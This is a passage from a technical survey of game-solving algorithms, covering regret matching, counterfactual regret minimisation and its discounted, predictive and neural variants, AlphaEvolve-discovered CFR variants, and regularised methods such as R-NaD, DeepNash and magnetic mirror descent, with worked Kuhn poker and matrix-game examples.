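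$$x^{t+1}(a)=\frac{\max(R^t(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R^t(b),0)}.$$

If no action has positive regret, the player chooses uniformly at random. In the earlier example, where a player chose rock 100 times against 60 papers and 40 rocks, the regrets are 100 for paper, 80 for scissors and 0 for rock. Under regret matching, the player therefore chooses paper with probability 5/9 and scissors with probability 4/9 in the next round.

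The rule has no step size to tune. Doubling every payoff doubles every regret and leaves the policy unchanged, which helps in a game tree where some decisions involve two chips and others two thousand.

A short proof shows that regret stays small. Let $g^t$ be the vector of regrets from round $t$ alone. Its average under the player's policy $x^t$ is zero, because that average is the policy's expected payoff minus itself. Since $x^t$ is proportional to the positive part of the stored regrets, $g^t$ is at right angles to that positive part. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the positive part grows by at most the squared length of $g^t$, which is at most $|A|\Delta^2$ for $|A|$ actions and payoffs that span a range of $\Delta$. After $T$ rounds the length is at most $\Delta\sqrt{|A|T}$, and no single regret can exceed it. Average regret per round therefore falls as $1/\sqrt T$ against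 any opponent.

### Counterfactual value

In a game tree, the learner at an information set $I$ needs a value for each action there. CFR uses the counterfactual value

$$v_i(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}(h)\,u_i(h\cdot a).$$

The sum runs over the positions $h$ in $I$. The weight $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent make all their moves on the way to $h$, and $u_i(h\cdot a)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff if it takes action $a$ at $h$ and everyone then follows their current policies. The weight leaves out the player's own moves, as if the player had been trying to reach $I$, which explains the word "counterfactual". The regret for an action in one iteration is its counterfactual value minus the average value of the current policy $\sigma^t$:

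$$r^t(I,a)=v_i(I,a)-\sum_b\sigma^t(I,b)\,v_i(I,b).$$

Each iteration of CFR then has three steps:

1. Go through the whole tree and compute $r^t(I,a)$ for every action at every information set.
2. Add these regrets to the running totals, and apply regret matching at each information set to get the next policy.
3. Add the current policy to a running average, weighted by the probability $\pi_i^t(I)$ that the player's own moves lead to $I$:

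$$\bar\sigma(I,a)=\frac{\sum_t\pi_i^t(I)\,\sigma^t(I,a)}{\sum_t\pi_i^t(I)}.$$

Fictitious self-play uses the same weights to average whole policies.

### Two iterations in Kuhn poker

Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker holds the queen and checks, and player 2 bets. Player 1 can fold and lose 1 chip, or call, which wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king. Player 1's information set has two positions, one for each card that player 2 may hold.

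All policies start out uniform. Each deal has probability 1/6 and player 2 bets half the time with either card, so each position has weight $\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac1{12}$. Player 1's own probability of checking, which is also a half, does not enter. The counterfactual values are

$$v(\text{fold})=\tfrac1{12}(-1)+\tfrac1{12}(-1)=-\tfrac16,\qquad v(\text{call})=\tfrac1{12}(2)+\tfrac1{12}(-2)=0.$$

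The current policy folds and calls with equal probability and has a value of −1/12. Folding therefore has a regret of −1/12 and calling has a regret of 1/12, so player 1 always calls in the second iteration.

| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each position | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Value of folding | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| Value of calling | 0 | 0 |
| Value of current policy | −1/12 | 0 |
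| Total regret for folding | −1/12 | −5/12 |
| Total regret for calling | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Probability that player 1 checks a queen | 1/2 | 0 |

The weights double in the second iteration because player 2 now always bets a jack or a king after a check. Player 1 now always opens by betting the queen, so it never reaches this decision. The regrets still change because their weights do not depend on player 1's own moves, but the average policy stays the same because the second iteration has zero weight in it. The average policy is still to call half the time, while the current policy is to always call. In equilibrium, player 1 calls here between one third and two thirds of the time.

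### The bound and its proof

CFR works because a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the regrets at its information sets. Let $\sigma^*$ be the best single policy in hindsight. Imagine a player who follows $\sigma^*$ and, at each decision, works out the gain from taking one action from $\sigma^*$ before returning to the current policy $\sigma^t$. These gains add up to the full difference in payoff:

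$$u_i(\sigma^*,\sigma^t_{-i})-u_i(\sigma^t)=\sum_I \pi_i^*(I)\sum_a\sigma^*(I,a)\,r^t(I,a),$$

where $\pi_i^*(I)$ is the probability that the player's own moves under $\sigma^*$ lead to $I$. Neither $\pi_i^*$ nor $\sigma^*$ depends on the iteration, so summing over all $T$ iterations replaces each $r^t(I,a)$ by the total regret $R^T(I,a)$. Probabilities are at most 1, and an average over actions is at most its largest term. Combining this with the bound for regret matching gives the result that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) state in *CFR-MIX*:

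$$\mathrm{Reg}_i\le\sum_I\max_a\max(R^T(I,a),0)\le|\mathcal I_i|\,\Delta\sqrt{|A|}\sqrt T,$$

where $|\mathcal I_i|$ is the number of player $i$'s information sets and $|A|$ the largest number of actions at any of them. By the theorem that links regret to equilibrium, the exploitability of the average policies is then at most of order $\Delta|\mathcal I|\sqrt{|A|}/\sqrt T$. In Kuhn poker, with six information sets per player, two actions at each and payoffs from −2 to 2, the bound works out at about $34/\sqrt T$. It would take 11.5 million iterations to guarantee an exploitability of 0.01 chips.

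The proof relies on perfect recall to take $\pi_i^*(I)$ outside the sum over positions. If players remember their own moves, all positions in $I$ have the same history of those moves and therefore the same $\pi_i^*$. If a player forgets an earlier move, $I$ can contain two positions that $\sigma^*$ reaches with different probabilities. The local regret then weights them wrongly, and keeping it small no longer bounds the regret for the whole game.

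Only the last step uses the zero-sum assumption. In a game with three players, or with payoffs that don't sum to zero, CFR still drives every player's average regret to zero, but this guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

### CFR+ and discounting

Oskari Tammelin's CFR+, from 2014, changes CFR in three ways: it resets negative total regrets to zero after every iteration, gives iteration $t$ a weight of $t$ in the average policy, and has the players take turns updating. In the Kuhn example, folding has a total regret of −5/12 after two iterations of CFR, so the player will not fold again until that total rises above zero. CFR+ would have reset the total to zero, so the player would start folding as soon as folding did better than the current strategy.

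A positive regret total can be just as slow to correct. Brown and Sandholm consider a choice between actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first policy is uniform and loses about 333,333 on average, so the first two actions have almost equal regrets of 333,333 and 333,334. Each later iteration changes these totals by at most 1 point. CFR and CFR+ both take 471,407 iterations before they always choose the best action. Linear CFR, which gives iteration $t$ a weight of $t$ in both the regrets and the average strategy, takes 970.

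Their discounted CFR generalises this idea. After iteration $t$ it multiplies positive totals by $t^\alpha/(t^\alpha+1)$, negative totals by $t^\beta/(t^\beta+1)$ and the accumulated average policy by $(t/(t+1))^\gamma$. With the recommended values of $\alpha=1.5$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=2$, it halves negative totals in every iteration and soon keeps almost all of the positive ones. This version beat CFR+ in every game that Brown and Sandholm tested, including parts of no-limit Texas hold'em. Linear CFR with the reset added did worse than either linear CFR alone or CFR+. In large games, discounting also reduces the work saved by skipping bad actions. Under plain CFR the regret of a bad action falls without limit, so a program can skip that part of the tree for many iterations, but with $\beta=0$ the regret levels off.

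Predictive CFR+, which Gabriele Farina and colleagues published in 2021, counts the latest regrets twice when choosing the next policy, on the assumption that the next round will resemble the last. Proved and observed speeds differ widely across the family:

| Variant | Proved rate for the average, simultaneous updates | Observed speed |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | $1/\sqrt T$ | Slowest of the five in most games |
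| CFR+ | $1/\sqrt T$, with twice the constant | Often faster than $1/T$, but slower in some games |
| Linear CFR | $1/\sqrt T$, with 1.15 times the constant | Very fast when some actions are costly mistakes |
| Discounted CFR | $1/\sqrt T$, with a larger constant | Faster than CFR+ in all of Brown and Sandholm's tests |
| Predictive CFR+ | $1/\sqrt T$ | Fastest on most benchmarks, weaker in poker |

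The proofs do not explain the ranking, since they give every variant the same rate and the faster variants worse constants. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* reports a game with three actions per player in which predictive regret matching⁺, the rule inside predictive CFR+, converges at only the $1/\sqrt T$ rate, so the $1/\sqrt T$ bound for the predictive variant is not merely loose.

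Taking turns opens a further gap between proof and practice. Suppose player 1 moves from $x^t$ to $x^{t+1}$ before player 2 responds. Player 1's regret then counts the payoff $u(x^t,y^t)$ and player 2's counts $u(x^{t+1},y^t)$, so the earned payoffs no longer cancel as they do in the regret theorem. The sum becomes

$$T\cdot\mathrm{NashConv}=\mathrm{Reg}_1+\mathrm{Reg}_2-\sum_t\big[u(x^{t+1},y^t)-u(x^t,y^t)\big].$$

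Under CFR+'s update, each new policy does at least as well as the old one against the policy the player just faced, so the bracket is never negative and the extra term can only help. The original convergence proof for CFR+ overlooked this issue, and Neil Burch and colleagues repaired the proof in 2019. Their repair requires the policy to be proportional to the stored regrets, which is no longer true once the program adds a prediction. Nguyen and colleagues note that nobody has proved a general convergence guarantee for alternating predictive regret matching⁺, even in normal-form games. Its CFR version is the equilibrium solver in Obscuro, the superhuman program for Fog of War chess.

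### Cepheus

In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ to essentially solve heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. A best response to their program, Cepheus, wins an average of 0.000986 big blinds per hand, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. They called the game essentially solved because a lifetime of play would not be enough to reliably tell so small an edge from luck. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over all those hands would have a standard error of about 0.0006 big blinds.

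Computing Cepheus's strategy took 1,579 iterations on a game with about $1.4\times10^{13}$ information sets, counted after merging hands that differ only in their suits. After that many iterations, the general bound for CFR still allows an exploitability hundreds of billions of times larger than the most a player can lose in a hand, so the evidence that Cepheus plays well comes entirely from computing a best response to it.

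Bowling and colleagues also left out the averaging step. They had observed that CFR+'s current policies usually approach equilibrium without it, and storing an average would have required a second table of the same size. Cepheus therefore plays the last iterate, although the theorem applies only to the average.

### When the last iterate converges

Cepheus's success does not generalise to every game. Cai (2023) found numerically in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games* that regret matching⁺ (the update inside CFR+), its alternating version and its predictive version can all fail to converge in the last iterate, even in a game with three actions per player.

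Predictive regret matching⁺ can become unstable because of its implicit step size. Adding a regret vector $g$ to stored regrets of length $N$ changes the policy by an amount of order $|g|/N$, so $1/N$ acts as the step size. $N$ can shrink, and the player's policy then starts to change abruptly, which makes the opponent's predictions inaccurate. Cai proves that smoothed variants, which prevent these jumps, converge in the last iterate, but gives no rate for this convergence. Their best iterate converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt t$. If the algorithm also restarts periodically, the last iterate converges linearly, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. But smoothing brings back a parameter to tune and slows the algorithm in practice.

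*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* avoids this with a variant called IREG-PRM⁺, in which $N$ can never fall. In each round, the player does the following:

1. It computes what each action would earn against the opponent's tentative policy, and adds these payoffs to the stored regrets.
2. It subtracts the same number from every entry, chosen so that the positive part keeps its old length, and plays in proportion to the result.
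3. It observes the actual payoffs and corrects the regrets for the error in the prediction.

The average iterate converges at a rate of $1/T$ and the best iterate at $1/\sqrt T$, both without tuning. In the paper's experiments, a gradient method that adapts its step size to past prediction errors performed about as well, which suggests that much of regret matching's speed comes from setting step sizes automatically.

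IREG-PRM⁺ evaluates the payoffs twice per round. In *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, Sullins and Kash (2026) save one evaluation by using the previous round's payoffs as the prediction. They prove the same two rates for simultaneous and alternating updates. Nguyen and colleagues drop the requirement that $N$ never falls. Their half-prediction rule counts the latest regrets one and a half times instead of twice. No other fixed multiplier satisfies the inequality used in their proof, although others might converge for different reasons. They also construct a game in which the rule's last iterate converges under alternating updates, but its NashConv stays above a positive constant under simultaneous updates. In CFR form, the half-prediction rule beat alternating predictive CFR+ in most comparisons across 15 games.

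Two papers from 2026 explain why the last iterate often converges linearly in experiments. In *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, Li and Huang (2026) prove that $N$ levels off under IREG-PRM⁺, so the step size converges to a positive limit. They then prove that the last iterate converges to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. To rule out drift among equilibria, they take any equilibrium $(a,b)$ and add the players' regrets weighted by $a$ and $b$. This sum never decreases and is bounded above, but it would be unbounded if the policies kept moving between equilibria.

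The linear rate needs two further conditions. The game must have a unique equilibrium, as almost all payoff matrices do. Near that equilibrium, the players drop all unused actions within one round, and the remaining dynamics are almost linear. They depend on the matrix $B$, which contains the payoffs for the actions in use minus the value of the game. If $\eta$ is the limiting step size and $\sigma$ a singular value of $B$ (a factor by which the matrix stretches some direction), let $\varepsilon=\eta\sigma$. The error in that direction shrinks per round by a factor of

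$$\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon^2)}.$$

Second, $\varepsilon$ must be below 1 for the largest singular value, since otherwise the error in that direction does not shrink. The overall rate is determined by the direction in which the error shrinks most slowly.

*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) derives the corresponding results for the version with one payoff evaluation per round:

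| | Largest $\varepsilon$ must be below | Best possible factor per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two evaluations, simultaneous | 1 | 0.87 |
| One evaluation, simultaneous | $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ | 0.71 |
| One evaluation, alternating | 2/3 | 0.71 |

When $\varepsilon$ is small, alternating updates converge about twice as fast as simultaneous ones. If the slowest direction has $\varepsilon=0.1$, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 230 rounds instead of about 450.

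No theorem guarantees that a run will end with a small enough step size. Li and Huang tested the two-evaluation version on 216 random games. The final step size was small enough in all 184 runs whose limit they could determine numerically, and the median ratio of predicted to measured rate was 1.000. They also construct a family of symmetric games in which, with exact arithmetic, the run settles at a point where the step size is not small enough. On an ordinary computer, rounding errors break the symmetry within a few hundred rounds, and the run moves on to a limit where it is.

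These linear rates apply to matrix games. The analysis does not cover game trees, where the payoffs at one information set depend on what the learners elsewhere are doing. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* does prove a $1/\sqrt T$ best-iterate rate for CFR, but only if some equilibrium uses every action at every information set. Even Kuhn poker does not meet this condition, since an equilibrium that reached every decision would never fold a king. Li and Huang's analysis still suggests a practical way to monitor progress in such games. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, the growth of $N^2$ in each round closely tracked NashConv, so a program could use it to monitor progress with 126 and 64 times fewer best-response computations, respectively.

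### Sampling the tree

Traversing the whole tree in every iteration is impossible in a very large game. Monte Carlo CFR, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2009, estimates the regrets from a sample of the tree. External sampling tries every action of one player but samples the moves of chance and the opponent, so it requires a simulator that can return to earlier positions. Outcome sampling plays through a single game and needs no simulator, but its estimates are much noisier.

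The noise comes from importance sampling, which divides each observed payoff by the probability of sampling it. Suppose an action is worth 1 point and the program tries it 10% of the time. The estimate is 10 when the program tries the action and 0 otherwise. This is right on average, but the sampling probabilities multiply over the course of a game. After five such choices, the estimate is 100,000 in an average of one game per 100,000 and 0 in the rest.

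### Neural versions

Deep CFR (Brown et al., 2019) replaces the table of regrets with a neural network. In each iteration, the program samples part of the tree, stores the sampled regrets in a memory and trains a network from scratch to predict the total regrets. Regret matching turns the predictions into the next policy, and another network learns the average policy from a second memory.

Brown and colleagues' bound on average regret after $T$ iterations has two terms. The first falls as $1/\sqrt T$, as in tabular CFR. The second does not shrink with more iterations and is proportional to the number of information sets and to the square root of the network's excess error, which is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds the lowest achievable on the stored data. The bound shows that small errors add a limited amount of regret, but in a large game the number of information sets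 makes it far too loose to give a useful guarantee for a policy. It also covers only the regret networks and does not include errors in the average-policy network.

Deep CFR performs best with external sampling, which needs the simulator. DREAM (2020) learns from single games and reduces the noise with a second network that predicts the value of each action from the full position, including the hidden cards. If the network's prediction for an action is $q$ and the sampled result is $v$, DREAM estimates the action's value as

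$$q+\frac{v-q}{\text{sampling probability}}$$

when it tries the action, and as $q$ otherwise. With a prediction of 0.9 in the example above, the estimate is 1.9 in one game out of ten and 0.9 in the rest. This still averages 1, and it varies much less than 10 and 0. But DREAM continues to divide by sampling probabilities, so in a long game a modest prediction error can turn into a large amount of noise.

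ESCHER, which Stephen McAleer and colleagues published in 2023, never divides by these probabilities. It uses the predicted value directly, so its estimate in the example is always 0.9. The player whose regrets are being updated follows a sampling policy that stays fixed throughout training, so that player's moves lead to a given information set with the same probability in every iteration. This multiplies all the regrets there by the same constant, which cancels in regret matching. However, a wrong prediction biases the regrets, and averaging over more games cannot remove the bias. ESCHER therefore needs an accurate value network, which takes a long time to train.

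Deep CFR and DREAM approximate plain or linear CFR, in which the regret totals are weighted sums of stored samples. Faster variants apply resets and discounts that depend on the previous total, so they cannot be applied to a memory that mixes samples from all iterations. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* instead trains each new network to match the previous network's prediction, after the reset and discount, plus the regret sampled in the current iteration. The predictive version adds another network that estimates the latest regrets, which are then counted twice when computing the policy.

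The method also replaces counterfactual regrets with advantages, the same quantities without the opponent's reach probability. Those probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude between information sets, a range that is hard for a network to fit. Removing them changes each iteration's weight. The paper proves that the new targets average to the true advantages but does not bound the exploitability of the resulting policy.

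In tests on eight smaller games, the two new algorithms converged faster than DREAM, outcome-sampling Deep CFR and neural fictitious self-play in most cases. In flop hold'em, a larger poker game, each program played 20,000 matches against five rule-based opponents:

| Program | Average reward (chips) |
|---|---|
| Deep CFR with outcome sampling | −7.8 ± 1.4 |
| DREAM | −2.0 ± 3.1 |
| Deep discounted CFR+ | 11.6 ± 1.2 |
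| Deep predictive discounted CFR+ | 11.3 ± 0.9 |

Discounting and resets seem to account for most of the gain in this game, since prediction added nothing measurable. A high score against five fixed opponents does not imply low exploitability, which the researchers measured only in the smaller games.

### Letting a language model rewrite the algorithm

Proofs give little guidance on which variant is fastest, so researchers have found most improvements by trial and error. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues automated the search with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, to edit a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions. AlphaEvolve could rewrite how CFR accumulates regrets, how it derives the policy from them, and how it averages policies. The researchers scored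 each version by its exploitability after 1,000 iterations, averaged over four training games: three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. They then tested the result on 14 other games without further changes.

The search produced an algorithm called VAD-CFR, which adjusts its discounts based on how much the regrets fluctuate. It reached the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games and never ranked below third against seven existing variants, including discounted and predictive CFR+.

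Li and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which mattered. The table converts their scores into the factor by which typical exploitability changed, leaving out the most extreme games. The last row shows WOP-CFR, a simpler algorithm that keeps only the first three parts.

| Change to VAD-CFR | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| No delay before averaging | 180,000 times higher | 100 times higher |
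| No separate discounts for positive and negative regrets | 16,000 times higher | 12 times higher |
| No prediction | 11 million times higher | 8 times higher |
| No boost for positive regrets | 9 times higher | 1.6 times higher |
| No adjustment for fluctuations | 7 times higher | 1.07 times higher |
| WOP-CFR | 6 times higher | 24% lower |

The adjustment that gave VAD-CFR its name therefore makes almost no difference outside the training games. WOP-CFR does worse than VAD-CFR on the training games but better on the others, which suggests that AlphaEvolve overfitted VAD-CFR to its training set. WOP-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 14 of the 18 games.

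WOP-CFR stays close to the earlier variants. It discounts positive regrets as discounted CFR does. In each of the 1,000 iterations, it multiplies negative regrets by between a third and a half, whereas discounted CFR halves them. It also adds a prediction whose weight fades over time, and raises positive regrets to the power 1.5 before turning them into probabilities. Its most important feature is that it leaves the first 500 policies out of the average. The search always scored programs after 1,000 iterations, so it is unclear whether 500 would suit a shorter or longer run.

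Li and colleagues ran the same kind of search on PSRO's meta-solver, with exact best responses and 100 rounds of PSRO. The evolved solver, SHOR-PSRO, and a simplified version, PM-PSRO, each had the lowest exploitability on 12 of the 18 games and ranked in the top three on all of them. PM-PSRO runs regret matching on the payoff table, except that it compares each policy's payoff with the unweighted average over the population instead of the payoff of the player's current mixture.

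Neither pair of algorithms has a convergence proof, and PM-PSRO's rule cannot solve every payoff table, as a small example shows. Suppose the opponent has a single policy, against which a player's three policies earn 1, 0.9 and 0. The plain average is 0.63, so the first two policies gain 0.37 and 0.27 per step. The player keeps mixing them at 58% and 42%, although the first is always better. Ordinary regret matching would settle on the first policy, because the second earns less than the mixture, so its regret keeps falling.

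The experiments are also narrower than the count of 18 games suggests. They come from a single run of AlphaEvolve, and the training and test sets share three families of games. All the games have fewer than 350,000 information sets, and the comparison includes no neural methods.

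## Regularised policy gradients

Neural versions of CFR have to estimate counterfactual values from samples and then reconstruct an average policy. An ordinary policy gradient method needs to do neither, but its policy can cycle in a zero-sum game. Regularised policy gradient methods keep the simple update but change the game by penalising each player for moving away from a reference policy, called the magnet. The penalty turns the cycle into an inward spiral, so the latest policy converges and a program can use it directly. However, it converges to the equilibrium of the altered game, and removing this bias takes a further step.

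### The regularised game

With a magnet $\rho$ and a temperature $\alpha$, player $i$ tries to maximise

$$u_i(\pi)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i,\rho_i),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two policies match and positive otherwise. If the magnet is uniform, the penalty has the same effect as a bonus for entropy, $-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. With the penalty, each player has exactly one best response to any opposing policy, which plays action $a$ with probability proportional to $\rho(a)e^{q(a)/\alpha}$, where $q(a)$ is the action's expected payoff.

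When both players respond to each other in this way with a uniform magnet, their policies form a quantal response equilibrium. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the concept in 1995 to model people who favour better actions but sometimes make mistakes. A two-player zero-sum game has exactly one such equilibrium for each positive temperature, even if it has many Nash equilibria.

The bias is easy to compute in a small game, where the table gives the row player's payoffs:

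| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −1 |
| Second | −1 | 1 |

Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose their first action. The first action earns the row player $5y-2$ more than the second, and it earns the column player $2-5x$ more. At the Nash equilibrium both differences are zero, so $x=y=0.4$. With a uniform magnet, the players instead satisfy

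$$x=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(5y-2)/\alpha}},\qquad y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-5x)/\alpha}}.$$

Solving these equations numerically gives:

| Temperature | Row player's $x$ | Column player's $y$ | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.098 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.0016 |

The magnet pulls both players' probabilities towards 0.5, but only the row player's ends up above 0.4. Once the row player chooses its first action too often, that action becomes less attractive to the column player. At low temperatures, exploitability is roughly proportional to the temperature.

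### Why the spiral turns inward

For multiplicative weights with infinitely small steps, the KL divergence between an equilibrium that uses every action and the current policies never changes, so play keeps returning to where it started. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, extended this recurrence result to games with hidden information and showed how a penalty breaks the cycle. They build the penalty into the reward. If the players choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, player 1 receives

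$$r_1(a_1,a_2)-\alpha\ln\frac{\pi_1(a_1)}{\rho_1(a_1)}+\alpha\ln\frac{\pi_2(a_2)}{\rho_2(a_2)},$$

and player 2 receives the negative of this. The first logarithm charges player 1 for choosing an action that its policy uses more often than the magnet does. The other is a transfer from player 2, which player 1 cannot influence and which keeps the game zero-sum.

Let $D(t)$ be the divergence from the current policies to the equilibrium of this regularised game, added up over both players. The penalty makes it shrink:

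$$\frac{dD}{dt}\le-\alpha D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D(t)\le D(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}.$$

A higher temperature therefore gives faster convergence to a more biased target.

In a game tree, the program adds the penalty at every decision. The guaranteed rate then falls from $\alpha$ to $\alpha\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is the lowest probability with which chance and the opponent lead to any information set during learning. Dividing each penalty by that probability restores the full rate, but makes the penalty hard to estimate from sampled games.

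### Regularised Nash Dynamics

Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but weakens the pull. Moving the magnet avoids this trade-off, because a good magnet causes little bias at any temperature. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) proves that if the magnet has a NashConv of $\epsilon$, the regularised equilibrium diverges from the magnet by at most $\epsilon/\alpha$. If the magnet is a Nash equilibrium, it is also the equilibrium of the regularised game.

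Perolat and his co-authors turned this idea into an algorithm that later work calls Regularised Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD:

1. Add the penalty for straying from the current magnet to the rewards. The first magnet is usually uniform.
2. Let the players learn in this regularised game until they reach its equilibrium.
3. Make that equilibrium the new magnet, and return to the first step.

In the example game, with the temperature fixed at 1, the magnets spiral in towards 0.4:

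| Magnet | Row player's $x$ | Column player's $y$ | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| After 1 move | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.098 |
| After 2 moves | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.078 |
| After 3 moves | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.049 |
| After 4 moves | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.041 |
| After 5 moves | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.030 |

The proof compares each magnet with a Nash equilibrium $\pi^*$. The equilibrium of the $k$-th regularised game satisfies $\pi_k(a)\propto\pi_{k-1}(a)e^{q(a)/\alpha}$ for each player. Taking logarithms, averaging over the actions of $\pi^*$ and adding up both players gives, in a matrix game,

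$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{k-1})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_k)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k,\pi_{k-1})+\frac{u(\pi_1^*,\pi_{k,2})-u(\pi_{k,1},\pi_2^*)}{\alpha}.$$

An equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent. The first payoff in the fraction is therefore at least the value and the second is at most the value, so the fraction is never negative. Each move brings the magnet closer to $\pi^*$ by at least the distance between the old magnet and the new one. The process can stop only when the magnet no longer changes, and at that point the penalty is zero and neither player can gain by a small change of policy, so the players are at a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

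Perolat and colleagues proved convergence for game trees in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action a nonzero probability. Even Kuhn poker does not meet this condition, but they conjectured that convergence holds without it. The theorem also assumes that the players solve every regularised game exactly.

In experiments with neural networks in Leduc poker, gradually lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.05 worked well, but the learner sometimes diverged at low temperatures. Moving the magnet made it possible to keep the temperature high, so the result depended less on finding the right temperature.

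### DeepNash

R-NaD became widely known through DeepNash, a DeepMind program for the board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank usually stays hidden until the piece meets an enemy piece. The game tree has about $10^{535}$ nodes. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon website in April 2022. This put it third in both the annual and the all-time rankings. It learned entirely from self-play and did not search during play. Kubicek and colleagues describe Ataraxos, a later program that does search, as superhuman.

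DeepNash follows the three steps of R-NaD, but each involves an approximation:

| In theory | In DeepNash |
|---|---|
| Players solve each regularised game | The magnet moves after a fixed number of learning steps, 10,000 at first and 100,000 later |
| The penalty switches to the new magnet at once | The program blends the old and new penalties over the first half of each stage |
| Players know the expected payoff of every action | A network learns from batches of 768 sampled games |
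| The policy has a separate entry for each information set | One network chooses all moves, based on the board, what is known about each piece and the last 40 moves |
| Steps are infinitely small | The program takes finite steps and limits large updates |
| Players use the policy they have learned | The program removes unlikely actions and corrects some obvious mistakes |

The last change was needed because the network gives every legal action some probability, including blunders. Each blunder is rare, but an opponent who keeps making safe waiting moves will eventually profit from one. In the final phase of training, the researchers therefore set probabilities below 3% to zero and rounded the rest to multiples of 1/32. They also added rules that apply only during play.

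Perolat and colleagues say that DeepNash converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but no one has measured its exploitability, since computing a best response in Stratego is impractical. The theorem covers only the exact algorithm, so the evidence for DeepNash itself is its match record, which includes win rates of at least 97% against eight older programs. Human players had little opportunity to look for a systematic weakness in fifty matches over two weeks.

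### Magnetic mirror descent

R-NaD has an outer loop that moves the magnet and an inner loop that solves a game. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, study a simpler algorithm, magnetic mirror descent. It applies the penalty to the policy update and leaves the reward alone:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a)q_t(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\Big\}.$$

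The first term is the expected payoff against the opponent's current policy. The next penalises distance from the magnet, and the last penalises distance from the player's current policy, so a small step size $\eta$ means a small change. The maximum has a closed form:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\Big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\Big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives multiplicative weights. With a positive temperature, the exponent $1/(1+\alpha\eta)$ shrinks the influence of earlier payoffs at every update. Multiplicative weights instead adds payoffs to a score that can grow without limit, which is harder for a neural network to represent.

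The next table compares the two rules in the example game. Both start from uniform policies and use $\eta=0.25$. Magnetic mirror descent also uses a uniform magnet and a temperature of 1.

| Updates | Multiplicative weights: $x$, $y$ | Exploitability | Magnetic mirror descent: $x$, $y$ | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.54, 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.53, 0.39 | 0.14 |
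| 10 | 0.31, 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.49, 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.19, 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.48, 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.40, 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.49, 0.39 | 0.09 |

Multiplicative weights circles the Nash equilibrium at a growing distance, while magnetic mirror descent settles at the quantal response equilibrium. Sokota and his co-authors prove that its distance $D_t$ from that equilibrium, measured in KL divergence, satisfies

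$$D_{t+1}\le\frac{D_t}{1+\eta\alpha}\qquad\text{if}\qquad\eta\le\frac{\alpha}{L^2},$$

where $L$ is the largest payoff in absolute value. This is linear last-iterate convergence. The condition on the step size balances two effects. A finite step pushes the players outward by an amount of order $\eta^2L^2$, and the penalty pulls them inward by an amount of order $\eta\alpha$.

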